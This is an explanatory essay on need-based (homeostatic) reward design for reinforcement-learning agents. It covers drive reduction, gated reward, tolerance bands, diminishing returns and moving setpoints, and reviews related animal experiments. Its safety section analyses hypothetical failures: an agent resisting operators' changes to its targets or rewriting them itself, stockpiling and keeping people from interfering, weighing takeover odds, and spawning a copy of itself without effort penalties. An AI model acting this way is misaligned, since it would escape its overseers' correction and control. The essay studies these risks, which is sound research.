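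The cancellation works only if the reward reflects every change in the drive, and a designer can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose the designer thinks it unfair to punish the agent for getting hungry and replaces all negative rewards with zero. The cycle of eating and waiting then earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, while staying at the setpoint still earns 1. The best policy is now to let the need return and then relieve it again, even though the reward depends on need at every step.

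A bonus for eating also lets total reward exceed the cap set by the starting drive. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a constant T to the reward for each meal, whatever the agent's need. With a squared drive and meals of size K, this has the same effect on the rewards as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). If T is 3 and K is 1, the setpoint effectively rises by 1.5, and a full agent earns 2 from one more meal and 0 from the next. In their simulation, agents that started 50 units short settled at the setpoint on ordinary food and above it on tasty food with the same nutritional content. This over-pursuit is milder than under the flat reward alone, because the growing penalty for a surplus eventually outweighs the bonus. But if the agent burns energy, it periodically has room for another meal and collects the bonus each time, so the starting drive alone no longer limits its total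 reward.

The last way to remove the cap is to reward the agent for the relief it expects from an outcome instead of the relief it gets. Keramati and Gutkin think animals do this, judging food and water by taste before digestion has any effect. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which thirsty animals worked for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. They accept that their theorem then holds only if the estimates are right on average. Suppose an agent with a deficit of 4 finds a sweetener that tastes like one unit of food but contains no energy. Each portion gives a reward of 7 but leaves the deficit at 4, so the next portion gives 7 again. With γ = 0.9 and an endless supply, the return is 70, although the starting drive was 16.

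## Other ways to tie reward to need

Drive reduction is one of several ways to make reward depend on need. Suppose an agent is two units short of food and finds a portion of one, two, three or five units, which it must eat whole or leave. Four designs would give these rewards for eating it:

| Design | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gated reward | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
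| Squared drive reduction | 3 | 4 | 3 | −5 |
| Penalty on the remaining drive | −1 | 0 | −1 | −9 |

Gated reward is the amount of food multiplied by the deficit before the meal. The penalty is the negative of the squared drive after the meal. Under drive reduction and the penalty, the best portion is the one that exactly fills the agent, and eating five units is worse than eating nothing. Under the other two designs, the largest portion is always best. Gated reward stops an agent between portions, because a full agent has a deficit of zero and earns nothing for the next one, but it does not discourage a portion that is too large.

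The penalty is 4 lower than drive reduction in every column. That 4 is the drive before the meal, which the agent can no longer change, so the two designs rank the portions identically. Over an endless run, they also have the same best policy if the reward depends only on needs. But drive reduction weights the remaining drive only (1 − γ) times as heavily as the penalty does, so relative to a task reward, the penalty is ten times as strong as drive reduction when γ = 0.9 and a hundred times as strong when γ = 0.99.

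The penalty is riskier when a run can end. An agent with a drive of 4 that it cannot reduce loses 4 at every step, for a discounted total of 40 with γ = 0.9, and it can avoid most of this loss by dying early. To remove that incentive, the designer has to penalize a dying agent as if its last drive had continued forever.

### Gated reward

Gated reward is simple to write and common in models of animals. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) defines the motivation for a resource as the desired level minus the current level, which is the deficit that gated reward uses. *Neural Networks With Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each reward by a motivation that can also be negative. Its example is salt, which normally repels rats but attracts them after a low-sodium diet. If the deficit can also be negative, an agent above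 its setpoint loses reward by eating.

Keramati and Gutkin show that multiplying amount by need is a linear approximation of drive reduction. For a squared drive, a deficit d and a portion K, the exact reward is

d² − (d − K)² = 2dK − K².

Drive reduction equals 2dK − K², where dK is the gated reward. For small bites, K² hardly matters, and the gated reward works nearly as well. For large portions, the K² term penalizes overshooting. Without it, the agent in the table earns 10 by eating five units at once, but 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 2 = 0 by eating them one at a time.

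Gated reward also lacks two of the properties that Keramati and Gutkin wanted from their drive. It doesn't make the agent risk-averse, since an agent with a deficit of 4 assigns a value of 8 both to two units for certain and to an even chance of four units or none. Thirst also doesn't reduce the agent's reward for food. To find out which formula animals follow, Keramati and Gutkin suggest offering a slightly hungry animal larger and larger portions. If reward is gated, it should keep rising with portion size, whereas drive reduction predicts that it will rise and then fall.

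### When a growing need costs nothing

Gated reward has a more serious flaw when the need grows over time, because the agent gets more reward by staying hungry. Suppose the agent's deficit grows by 1 at each step and the agent eats one unit per step, so the deficit stays constant. The agent gets a reward of 10 per step if it holds the deficit at 10, but only 1 per step if it holds the deficit at 1.

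A patient agent will delay eating to get hungrier. If it starts with a deficit of 1 and can either eat one unit or skip the meal at each step, it does best to skip meals until its deficit reaches γ/(1 − γ). This threshold is 9 with γ = 0.9 and 99 with γ = 0.99. Drive reduction gives no such incentive. Holding the deficit at any level earns 0 per step, because the need grows by as much as each meal reduces it, and the agent gains by eating down to the setpoint whenever it can.

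Shuvaev and colleagues trained agents under a reward of this kind, in a grid with one room each for water, food, sleep and play. An agent in a room earned a reward equal to its current need for that room's resource, and that need then dropped to zero. Its other needs grew by 1 per step up to a cap, without reducing its reward. With a high cap, an agent that stays in one room alternates between earning 0 and 1, an average of 1/2 per step. Alternating between two rooms earns 1 per step. Circling through all four rooms, with three steps in each, earns an average of 10/3 per step, because the agent earns 9 on entering a room after nine steps away, then 0, then 1.

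The trained networks circled when the cap was high and alternated between two rooms when it was low. Circling serves all four needs, while staying put leaves three of them unmet, but the agent also earns more reward by letting its needs build up before relieving them. In one test, the researchers raised the cap to 15, higher than any value the network had trained on. The network added two idle steps in one room to each round. The other three needs then climbed to 11 instead of 9 before the agent relieved them, and the average reward rose from 3.33 to 3.36.

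The agents could learn this well only if they observed their needs. When Shuvaev and colleagues hid the needs from the network but left the reward unchanged, only one of 41 trained agents learned to circle. Most alternated between two rooms, and 13 did worse than an agent that moved at random.

In another version, one of the four rooms represented smoking. The need for it could grow to 10, while the needs for the other three stopped at 1. Agents stayed near the smoking room and kept returning to it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, they went back in as soon as they left, but with higher discount factors they stayed away longer and let the craving build. Shuvaev and colleagues compare these patterns to differences among human smokers. For a designer, the patterns are a warning that raising the discount factor makes this flaw worse.

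Penalizing growth of the need, by subtracting the growth times the current deficit, fixes only part of the problem. Holding a deficit of 10 then earns 0, the same as holding a deficit of 1. But the agent can still gain by letting the need build up and then meeting it all at once, because the formula multiplies each change by the deficit at the start of that change. If the need grows from 0 to 10 in single steps, the penalties total 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45. Eating ten units at once then earns 10 × 10 = 100, which leaves a net reward of 55 per cycle before discounting. Under squared drive reduction, the penalty for the growth and the reward for the meal are both 100.

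### Tolerance bands

Many needs do not require an exact level. A designer can allow for this with a tolerance band, a range around the setpoint in which the drive is zero. Suppose the band extends one unit to each side of the setpoint, and the drive outside it is the square of the distance to the nearest edge. The agent in the table then gets a reward of 1 for a portion of one, two or three units and −3 for a portion of five.

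Inside the band, the agent has no reason to make small corrections, so it is free to do other work. But it also has no reason to stop eating before it reaches the upper edge, so even a slight extra reward for food will make it eat until it gets there.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) includes such an extra reward in a set of text simulations for language models. In one, the model has to keep a level near a target. At each step the level rises by the amount the model consumes, then changes by a random whole number from −5 to 3, which averages −1. The model earns 1 for each unit it consumes. There is no penalty within 10 units of the target, but beyond that the penalty is ten times the full distance from the target, so it jumps from 0 to 110 at a distance of 11.

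The simulation lists the reward for consumption and the penalties separately and does not total them. If a designer added them up, the sum would be a reasonable reward, even though every unit consumed adds the same amount. Over a whole run, consumption equals the amount lost to random changes plus the net rise in the level. The model cannot affect the random changes, so without discounting it can gain at most 10 more reward by ending at the top of the band than by ending at the target. Going near the top is also risky, because one upward change could trigger a penalty of at least 110. A fixed reward for consumption therefore does little harm here, because the penalty limits the level and the level limits how much the model can consume.

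### Diminishing returns

Some outcomes have no natural setpoint. For example, it is hard to name an amount of money that is too much, although an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who has many. Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider setpoints suited to bounded biological needs, and diminishing returns to resources that are useful for other ends and have no upper limit.

In the simulation of diminishing returns, the model adds up to ten units per step to two running totals, which start at 110 and 120. Its reward is the increase in the base-1.01 logarithm of each total. One unit added to a total of 110 earns about 0.91, and one unit added to a total of 1,100 earns about 0.09. A unit added to the smaller total always earns more, so the model has a reason to divide its effort. A separate penalty also discourages imbalance. However, the logarithm never levels off, and every doubling of a total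 earns another 70 or so.

The curve 1 − e^(−αw) does level off, where w is the total and α sets how fast the returns diminish. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses this curve for money, apart from a constant that makes no difference, with α = 0.01 per dollar. The first $100 is worth 0.63, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09, and no total is worth more than 1.

Either curve can make an agent leave the endless food supply after a certain number of meals, which a flat reward cannot do. The agent leaves for the five-step task once the task's reward R exceeds 6.24 times the reward for the next meal. If meals earn the increase in 1 − e^(−0.1w), that threshold starts at 0.59 and falls to 0.22 after ten meals, so an agent with a task worth 0.3 leaves after seven meals. But the reward for another meal never falls to zero, so an agent with nothing else to do keeps eating forever.

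Under the exponential curve, existing wealth scales the value of every possible gain by the same factor, because e^(−α(w + x)) = e^(−αw)e^(−αx). An agent with $10,000 therefore chooses between two bets exactly as an agent with no money would. With α = 0.01, both would accept about $57 in place of an even chance of $200 or nothing. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* treats this as an advantage, because a trainer can reward the right choice without knowing what the agent already owns. The scaling also means that wealth makes the agent less interested in money only when the alternative is something outside the curve, such as the task reward R.

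### What the total should count

Diminishing returns prevent endless collection only if they apply to an accumulated total. Suppose the agent instead earns ln(1 + k) for eating k units in a step. Returns then diminish within each step but reset at the next. Eating one unit per step earns 0.69 every time, and the threshold for leaving stays at 4.33 however much the agent has eaten. This design even encourages repetition, since eating ten units in one step earns 2.40, while eating one unit in each of ten steps earns 6.93 before discounting.

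*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses a related family of curves to combine rewards. For a reward C, the curve is (C^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1 − ρ), or ln C when ρ = 1, and a higher ρ bends it more. With ρ = 2 it is 1 − 1/C, which never reaches 1. The curves are meant to make rewards count for less above a satisfactory level and to give very low rewards more weight. Applying such a curve to each of an answer's scores reduces the gain from pushing one quality to an extreme while another stays poor. It does not reduce the reward for the next answer, which is fine as long as people want every answer, but it would give a model no signal that it had produced enough of them.

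The designer still has to decide what the accumulated total w measures. If w counts everything the agent has ever eaten, a starving agent that has eaten well for a long time gets almost no reward for food. If w is the agent's current store, food becomes rewarding again when the agent is hungry, but the designer must also subtract reward for losses. Otherwise, an agent rewarded by the logarithm can repeatedly let its store fall from 10 to 1 and refill it, gaining ln 10, or about 2.3, each time. Once losses count too, the design is drive reduction with minus the logarithm of the store as the drive, except that this drive has no setpoint and keeps falling as the store grows.

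### A fixed bonus on top of drive reduction

A reward can also combine a part that depends on need with a part that doesn't. Keramati and Gutkin, for example, add a fixed bonus T for very tasty food. If the drive is squared, this bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the meal size. With T = 8 and meals of one unit, an agent that looks only one step ahead stops eating four units above its actual setpoint.

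If food is always available and the body uses the same amount of energy at every level, a patient agent also does best to stay four units above the setpoint rather than eat more. As its body uses up the surplus, the drive falls and the agent gets back what it lost by overeating, but it loses the same amount again when it refills the store.

The agent does go further above the setpoint if the example is changed so that food is available only at every tenth step and the agent uses one unit per step. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is then to eat until the store is eight units above the setpoint. An agent without the bonus would also eat to four units above the setpoint to prepare for the shortage, so the bonus adds the other four.

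Patience matters much more if a fuller store drains faster, as when a heavier body burns more energy. Each extra unit of surplus then lets the agent eat more meals over time, and each meal brings another bonus. Suppose each unit of surplus adds 0.01 units to the energy used per step, food is always available and the agent can eat any fraction of a meal. The best level is then about 4.4 units above the setpoint with γ = 0.9, 8 with γ = 0.99 and 44 with γ = 0.999.

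All of this assumes a squared drive. If the drive were the plain distance from the setpoint, each surplus unit would reduce the reward by 1, and an agent with a bonus of 8 per unit would never stop.

Keramati and Gutkin introduced the bonus to model binge eating of foods high in fat, sugar or salt. In their simulation, agents settled above the setpoint when only tasty food was available. When agents could choose between tasty and ordinary food, they preferred the tasty food and again stayed above the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin added the bonus to produce overeating, so the simulation shows that such a term is enough to cause it, but is not evidence that animal brains contain one.

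More specifically, the formula predicts that tasty food with less nutrition should push the agent further past its setpoint. With T = 8, the shift is one unit for meals of four units and eight units for meals of half a unit. Keramati and Gutkin also note that the bonus has the same effect as underestimating the internal state by T/(2K). With one-unit meals, an agent with a bonus of 8 would behave identically to one whose gauge reads four units too low, so a researcher would have to inspect the reward and the gauge to tell which was at fault.

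### Targets that move

So far, every setpoint has been a constant chosen by the designer. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that setpoints that adapt to experience could explain drug tolerance, and with it addiction and obesity. Yoshida and colleagues describe a later model of cocaine addiction along these lines, in which drug intake escalates. They also cite a proposal that people's financial goals act as setpoints for money.

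Over-pursuit can recur even under drive reduction if the setpoint rises whenever the agent reaches it. Suppose an agent starts one unit below its setpoint, and each time it reaches the setpoint, the setpoint moves up by one unit on the next step. With a squared drive, the agent gets a reward of 1 for eating and −1 when the setpoint moves. If it eats again after every move, its rewards alternate between 1 and −1, and with γ = 0.9 its return is about 0.53, compared with 0.1 if it eats once and stops. The agent therefore does better to keep eating indefinitely, even though its total reward can never exceed its starting drive of 1.

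Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a different kind of changing target for agents that choose their own goals. The agent picks the goal with the largest V − V̂, where V is the goal's true value, meaning the expected return from pursuing it, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of that value. As the agent learns about a goal, V̂ approaches V, the difference shrinks to zero and the agent chooses another goal. An agent that simply maximized reward would keep choosing the nearest goal it could reach.

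Suppose food has a true value of 10 and the agent estimates it at 4, while a task has a true value of 5 and an estimate of 1. The differences are 6 and 4, so the agent chooses food. Once it has learned food's true value, the difference for food is 0, and it chooses the task.

This works only for the choice between goals. While the agent pursues one goal, Gershman holds the estimate fixed, and subtracting a fixed estimate from the return does not change which policy is best. The calculation is the same as potential-based shaping with V̂ as the potential. An agent that has chosen food therefore still does best to keep eating until it chooses again.

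Gershman also considers a mixture, V − (1 − a)V̂, where a lies between 0 and 1, so that an agent still prefers better goals once it knows them all. With a = 0.2, the agent turns from food to the task after learning the value of food, because food scores 2 and the task scores 4.2. Once it has also learned the value of the task, the task's score falls to 1 and the agent goes back to food.

Gershman supports the idea with evidence that people get used to good things. For example, people who eat the same food repeatedly enjoy it less and then eat less of it. But a target based on expectation does not measure need. Without the mixture, a starving agent that knows exactly what food is worth gives food a score of zero, while a full agent that underestimates food gives it a positive score. The agent also never has enough, because Gershman designed the rule to keep the agent looking for new goals.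 The proposal is theoretical, and Gershman notes that it is not yet a practical algorithm.

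## Whether need-based goals would make a capable agent safer

An agent that keeps eating when it no longer needs food mostly wastes time, but a far more capable agent could do great harm by pursuing a goal without limit. Some AI safety researchers see need-based goals as part of the solution.

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, makes the fullest case in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025). Pihlakas would give an agent many goals, each with a target, and penalize the agent by the square of its distance from each target. The goals need not concern the agent's own condition. One could be to fill an order for 100 paperclips, and another to keep the number of people harmed at zero.

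An agent with a target has less to gain from extreme action. Suppose the agent has made 98 paperclips and finds a plan with a 1% chance of producing a million more and a 99% chance of losing the 98. If every paperclip adds 1 to the reward, the plan's expected reward is about 10,000, so the agent takes the gamble. Under the squared penalty with a target of 100, no plan can reduce the penalty by more than 4, and losing all the paperclips would raise it from 4 to 10,000.

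Pihlakas also expects that having several needs will limit how far an agent pursues any one of them, since eating double does not make up for going without water. If food and water each have a target of 10, an agent with 20 units of food and no water does as well under a plain sum as one with 10 of each. Under squared penalties, it loses 200 and the balanced agent loses nothing. The agent can rest once every need is close to its target.

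Beren Millidge similarly argues in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* that if the acceptable range is broad and easy to reach, an agent has much less reason to seek power, meaning resources and options that would help with almost any goal.

### Levers on a trained agent

Millidge adds that needs could let people redirect an agent after training. One method is to learn a separate estimate of future reward for each need, then add the estimates using adjustable weights. Suppose the estimates for turning left are 5 for food and 1 for water, and those for turning right are 1 and 4. With both weights at 1, left scores higher, 6 to 5. If an operator halves the weight on food, right scores higher, 4.5 to 3.5, and the agent turns right without retraining.

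The sums are exact only for the policy that the estimates describe, so changing the weights a lot can make them misleading. A commenter objected that blending two good policies can produce a bad one, as when a driver averages a left turn and a right turn. Millidge calls the evidence for such control in large networks speculative. Humans are an imperfect precedent, because many people would probably remove their regulating loops if they could, to enjoy pleasure that never fades.

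People can control an agent through its targets only if it lets them change those targets. Pihlakas argues that an agent built to expect new targets has little reason to resist them, but this depends on which target the agent uses to judge the future. Suppose the agent has 100 paperclips, its current target is 100, and an operator is about to lower the target to 50. If the agent judges the future by its current target, ending up with 50 paperclips would mean a penalty of 2,500 per step, so it gains by blocking the change. If it judges the future by whatever target is in force at the time, it has no such reason to block the change, but it can erase its penalty by changing the target itself, for example to 98 when it has 98 paperclips. Pihlakas lists as an open problem how to make an agent accept new targets without bringing them about.

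An agent works as hard to maintain a badly chosen target as a good one, but an unreachable target is worse. Under squared penalties, the next unit of progress reduces the penalty by 199 for a need that is 100 units short, but by only 9 for a need that is 5 units short. The need with the unreachable target therefore draws effort away from the others for as long as the agent can make any progress on it. Pihlakas accepts that an agent would sometimes have to abandon such a goal.

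### Why a regulator is never finished

The agent with 98 paperclips turned down a plan that would probably fail, but a plan that will probably succeed is harder to rule out. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the reference pages of the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars add nothing to its score, but it still prefers a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always adds a little more certainty, its best policy is to use all the energy it can get.

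The incentive is much larger for an agent that has to keep a need in range indefinitely. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the need is in range, can never bring the need back once it leaves, and has a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

| Chance of staying in range at each step | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 |
| 0.9999 | 99.0 |
| 0.99999 | 99.9 |

Raising the chance from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the expected value of a one-off task worth 1, but 40.7 for this regulator. So even a modest target can give an agent a strong reason to stockpile supplies and keep people from interfering.

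A bounded goal still makes some power grabs unattractive. An agent with a 99% chance of success on a one-off task has no reason to attempt a takeover with a 90% chance of working, whereas an agent with an unlimited goal might accept much worse odds. But the bounded agent would gain from a takeover that was 99.9% sure to work, so the protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about agents in general. It argues that in many situations the options can't be ranked by how much power they give, so a general tendency to seek power predicts little. The tendency should predict more, it argues, when an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

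### Costs on effort

If the regulator in the table loses 1 unit of reward for each tenfold cut in risk, it makes two cuts from its starting point of 0.99 and then stops, because a third would gain only 0.9. An agent may also have to economize on computation, and Kinniment (2022) points out in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* that such an agent has to limit its search for better plans.

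A commenter on Pihlakas's essay objected that an agent could get around such penalties by delegating. For example, an AI might want exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and dislike effort. It would find building a fortress around the bin too much work, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself with the dislike of effort deleted. The copy would build the fortress.

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen but disputed that making the copy would have no downside for the agent. The original agent would be responsible for the copy's actions, and any harm the copy did to the original's other goals should count against the plan. This reply works only if the original agent's goals cover the harm and the agent foresees it. Pihlakas also noted that someone who orders 100 paperclips usually wants to take them away, so the agent need not guard them forever. That is a good reason to write goals as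 tasks that end, where possible, since a regulator that has finished its task no longer has a large stake in the future. Pihlakas regards need-based goals as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Settling for good enough

Another reply is to change how the agent chooses between plans. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold, such as 0.95, so it has no need to improve on a plan that scores 0.99. But it may still choose an extreme plan, since those also pass.

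Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may find it easiest to become a maximizer, an agent that always takes the best plan. One commenter gave the example of a satisficer on a game show whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a round where it can take 9 or wait for 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximizer would wait for the 10, so it expects 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its threshold only by rewriting itself.

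Another commenter replied that an upper limit removes this incentive. An agent whose goal is to have more than 8 paperclips and fewer than 11 would do worse at that goal if it turned into one that makes as many as possible. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer, only with a bounded score. Both points seem right. A setpoint keeps the agent from pursuing too many paperclips, but the agent can still seek more certainty that it has the right number.

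Some designs don't search for the best plan. *Mild optimization* describes the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of outcomes, for example the top 1%, judged against what would happen if it did nothing. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* starts from agents that try to make the expected value of some variable equal a target. If the target is a 0.95 chance of success, a plan with a 0.999 chance misses it. A designer could combine either rule with need-based goals, but most of the safety would then come from the rule.

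### Wide bands and soft limits

A wide band reduces the risk that the agent has to guard against. If a level moves up or down by one unit at random at each step, it takes 100 steps on average to reach an edge when both edges are 10 units away, and 10,000 steps when both are 100 units away. Making the band ten times as wide therefore makes departures a hundred times rarer, with no effort from the agent. But the designer must be able to tolerate every level inside the band.

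A soft limit, such as the squared penalty, gives the agent little reason to pursue perfect stability, because a deviation of one unit adds a penalty of only 1. But a one-in-a-million chance of a deviation of 1,000 also has an expected penalty of 1, so the agent should put as much effort into preventing it as into preventing a certain deviation of one unit. Pihlakas warns of an agent that devotes endless resources to checking that it is safe, and proposes diminishing returns for safety goals too. If the penalty levels off, though, an agent already far from its target has little reason to avoid a gamble, since failure would add little to its penalty.

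### Two theoretical warnings

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that decision rules other than maximization can also tend to seek power. In their example, Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. For any assignment of values that makes death best, swapping death's value with the cherry's or with the apple's gives two assignments that make survival best. Survival is therefore best under most assignments. The same counting argument applies to many decision rules whose choices can be redirected by changing their inputs, a property they call retargetability.

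An agent that people can steer by changing its needs may well have this property, which would count against Millidge's proposal. But the theorem is about the number of possible settings, and it does not predict what an agent will do under the setting its designer chose.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider any fixed reward for outcomes, bounded or not. They ask how much information the reward must carry about what people want if a fully capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold V†. Under their conditions, the answer is at least

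(1/p) × KL(V†, q) bits.

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. q is close to zero when optimizing an arbitrary reward usually goes badly. KL measures how far apart two probabilities are, and is about 2.3 bits when V† = 0.5 and q = 0.01. If p is one in a billion, the reward must carry 2.3 billion bits, whereas three setpoints stored as 32-bit numbers hold 96 bits.

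The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. That is a strong assumption, since setpoints are useful because similar levels are about equally good. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of equally good outcomes and argue that the requirement stays about as large if the outcomes within each group can be reached in the same circumstances.

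They suggest limiting the agent's capability or updating its reward as it acts. People would be updating a need-based reward if they adjusted the levers in response to what they saw. Movement of the gauge alone does not count as an update, because the reward's formula stays the same.

### What people have tested

The safety case and most of the objections to it rest on arguments rather than experiments. Pihlakas has used soft and hard limits in workforce-planning software for 15 years, but that software is very different from an agent that can copy itself. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), Pihlakas also built gridworld tests for failures such as maximizing a quantity that should be kept at a target. Those tests can show whether an agent learns to respect a target, but not whether a highly capable agent that does so is safe. Metoyer tested the cap on total reward, and many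 agents still abandoned their task.

### Whose need should the reward read?

An agent that keeps itself fed may still let others starve. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested when such an agent would help a partner. In its simplest environment, each of two agents has high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step. Only one agent, the possessor, can act, and it either eats the food or passes it to its partner. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

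Yoshida and Man trained possessors under four conditions, with 20 runs each. In the first, the possessor could see only its own energy, and its drive depended only on that energy. In the second, it could also see its partner's energy. In the third, it could not see its partner's energy, but half of its partner's drive was added to its own. In the fourth, it could see its partner's energy and had the same added drive.

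Possessors learned to keep their partners alive only when their own drive depended on their partner's, and seeing the partner's need was not enough by itself. Possessors with this linked drive that could not see the need passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could see it passed food more selectively, when the partner was in need. The basic result was the same in two further environments, where agents had to move around to fetch and deliver food.

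The reward explains why. Low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. A well-fed possessor that passes the food takes a 10% risk of becoming low itself, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. If its partner is low and the partner's drive counts for half in its own, passing the food also lowers the possessor's drive by 1.47. If the partner's drive doesn't count, the possessor takes the risk and gains nothing. The partner's starvation also ends the run, but a possessor that can keep itself fed loses no reward when that happens, because rewarding drive reduction gives 0 for staying in the same state.

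Yoshida and Man then hid the partner's energy and let the possessor see only an outward expression of it, a list of five numbers. Both agents produced expressions the same way, so the possessor could train a decoder on its own energy and expressions, then apply it to its partner's expressions. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in a world with five positions.

| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
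|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Sight of the decoded need | 342 | 295 |
| A drive that included the decoded need | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| That drive and sight of the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| That drive and sight of the decoded need | 2,812 | 1,182 |

The results in the lower three rows vary widely between runs, with margins of 368 to 802 steps either way. Even an untrained decoder helped when the need entered the possessor's drive. This surprised Yoshida and Man, who could not fully explain it.

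The study supports only the narrow conclusion that, in these small worlds, the agent had to be rewarded for helping. The decoder also relied on the two agents expressing their needs identically, but a machine and a person express theirs differently. And a helper that works from expressions could earn the same reward by making its partner look well fed instead of feeding it.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that looks after people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals. The agent softly maximizes a measure of this ability that gives extra weight to people with little power. They cautiously suggest this might be safer than maximizing a direct measure of what people want.

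### Reward design as a field

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that researchers badly neglect the choice of reward. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has only a few paragraphs on it, and that the rest is about how to maximize whatever reward the designer picked. Yet a tiny change in the reward can transform what an agent learns. An agent rewarded for losing a board game instead of winning becomes an expert at losing. Byrnes also thinks neuroscientists study how the brain learns from reward much more than what it finds rewarding, and wants a field devoted to reward design.

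One commenter doubted that such a field could get far, arguing that a very capable system tends toward extreme solutions if it optimizes any single number hard enough. On this view, no cleverly designed number looks stable on its own. The objection also applies to an agent with several needs, because the squared penalties still add up to one number. Armstrong likewise argues that a satisficer with two thresholds is equivalent to one with a single threshold applied to whichever goal is doing worse.

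Byrnes leaves open whether a safe reward exists and says it would be useful to know if none does. The commenter would put more weight on other parts of the design, such as pretraining, limits on the agent's environment and tools for inspecting what it has learned. A reader of Pihlakas's essay suggested giving a language model five quite different problems at once during training and making it divide its time among them, so that it gets used to leaving a problem once it has done enough.

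## What animal experiments show about need, reward and habit

Animals usually stop eating when they are full, so experiments on them are a natural way to study need-based reward. An experimenter can change an animal's need without changing its surroundings, then observe how quickly its behavior changes in response.

### Water in the mouth and water in the stomach

Keramati and Gutkin draw on an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water in the mouth. The experimenters then switched off the green key and added a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key gave water in the mouth. For the other, it sent the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The first group took up the yellow key and pecked it until their thirst was gone, but the second never took it up, although the water would have relieved their thirst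 just as well.

The experimenters also varied the proportion of water delivered by each route. The animals always stopped working after the same total amount, so satiety depended on all the water that reached the body, while reward depended on the water they could taste.

Keramati and Gutkin represent this with two quantities. K is what an outcome actually adds to the internal state H, and K̂ is what the animal expects it to add, judging by taste. The reward is the expected drop in drive, D(H) − D(H + K̂), but the internal state moves to H + K. Suppose an animal is four units short of water, its drive is the square of the deficit, and each peck delivers one unit. If all the water goes through the mouth, the reward for the first peck is 16 − 9 = 7. If only half does, the reward is 16 − 3.5² = 3.75. Either way, four pecks remove the deficit and a fifth brings a negative reward. Keramati and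 Gutkin predict that animals receiving half their water by mouth will work more slowly and take longer to fill up.

Taste can also be a poor guide to whether a substance will meet an animal's needs. Saccharin is sweet but has no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek it because they overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. Rats short of sodium make a similar mistake with lithium chloride. They like it as much as table salt, probably because it stimulates the same taste nerves, but it cannot replace the missing sodium.

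*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) models these choices with an agent that can correct its estimate. After each drink, K̂ moves a fraction ε of the way toward the drink's actual effect. The earlier agent earns 7 for every portion of a sweetener with no energy, because its estimate never changes. If it instead learned with ε = 0.1, its estimate would shrink by a tenth after each portion, and the rewards from an endless supply would total only about 75, even without discounting. An agent can therefore correct over-pursuit caused by a wrong estimate, as long as it can measure what each portion really did.

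### A repellent cue becomes attractive

Correcting an estimate takes experience, but Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested whether rats could respond correctly to a need they had never had. A metal lever slid into the chamber with a sound, and then the rat received a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. Sugar water followed a lever on the opposite wall, and nothing followed a third lever. The liquids arrived whether or not the rat touched a lever. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

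The researchers then injected drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day they presented the levers again, at first without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They treated the other two levers as before. When the researchers repeated the test days later, the rats' salt balance had recovered and the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the shortage.

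A simple trial-and-error learner could not have done this. Temporal-difference learning, the standard method, stores a value V for each cue. When a reward r directly follows the cue, the learner updates that value:

V ← V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and a reward of −1 for each squirt, the salt lever's value is about −0.99 after 50 pairings. The injection changes the body but leaves this number alone, so the learner would still avoid the lever. If salt now earned 0.5, the learner would need 11 tastings to raise the value above zero. The rats needed none.

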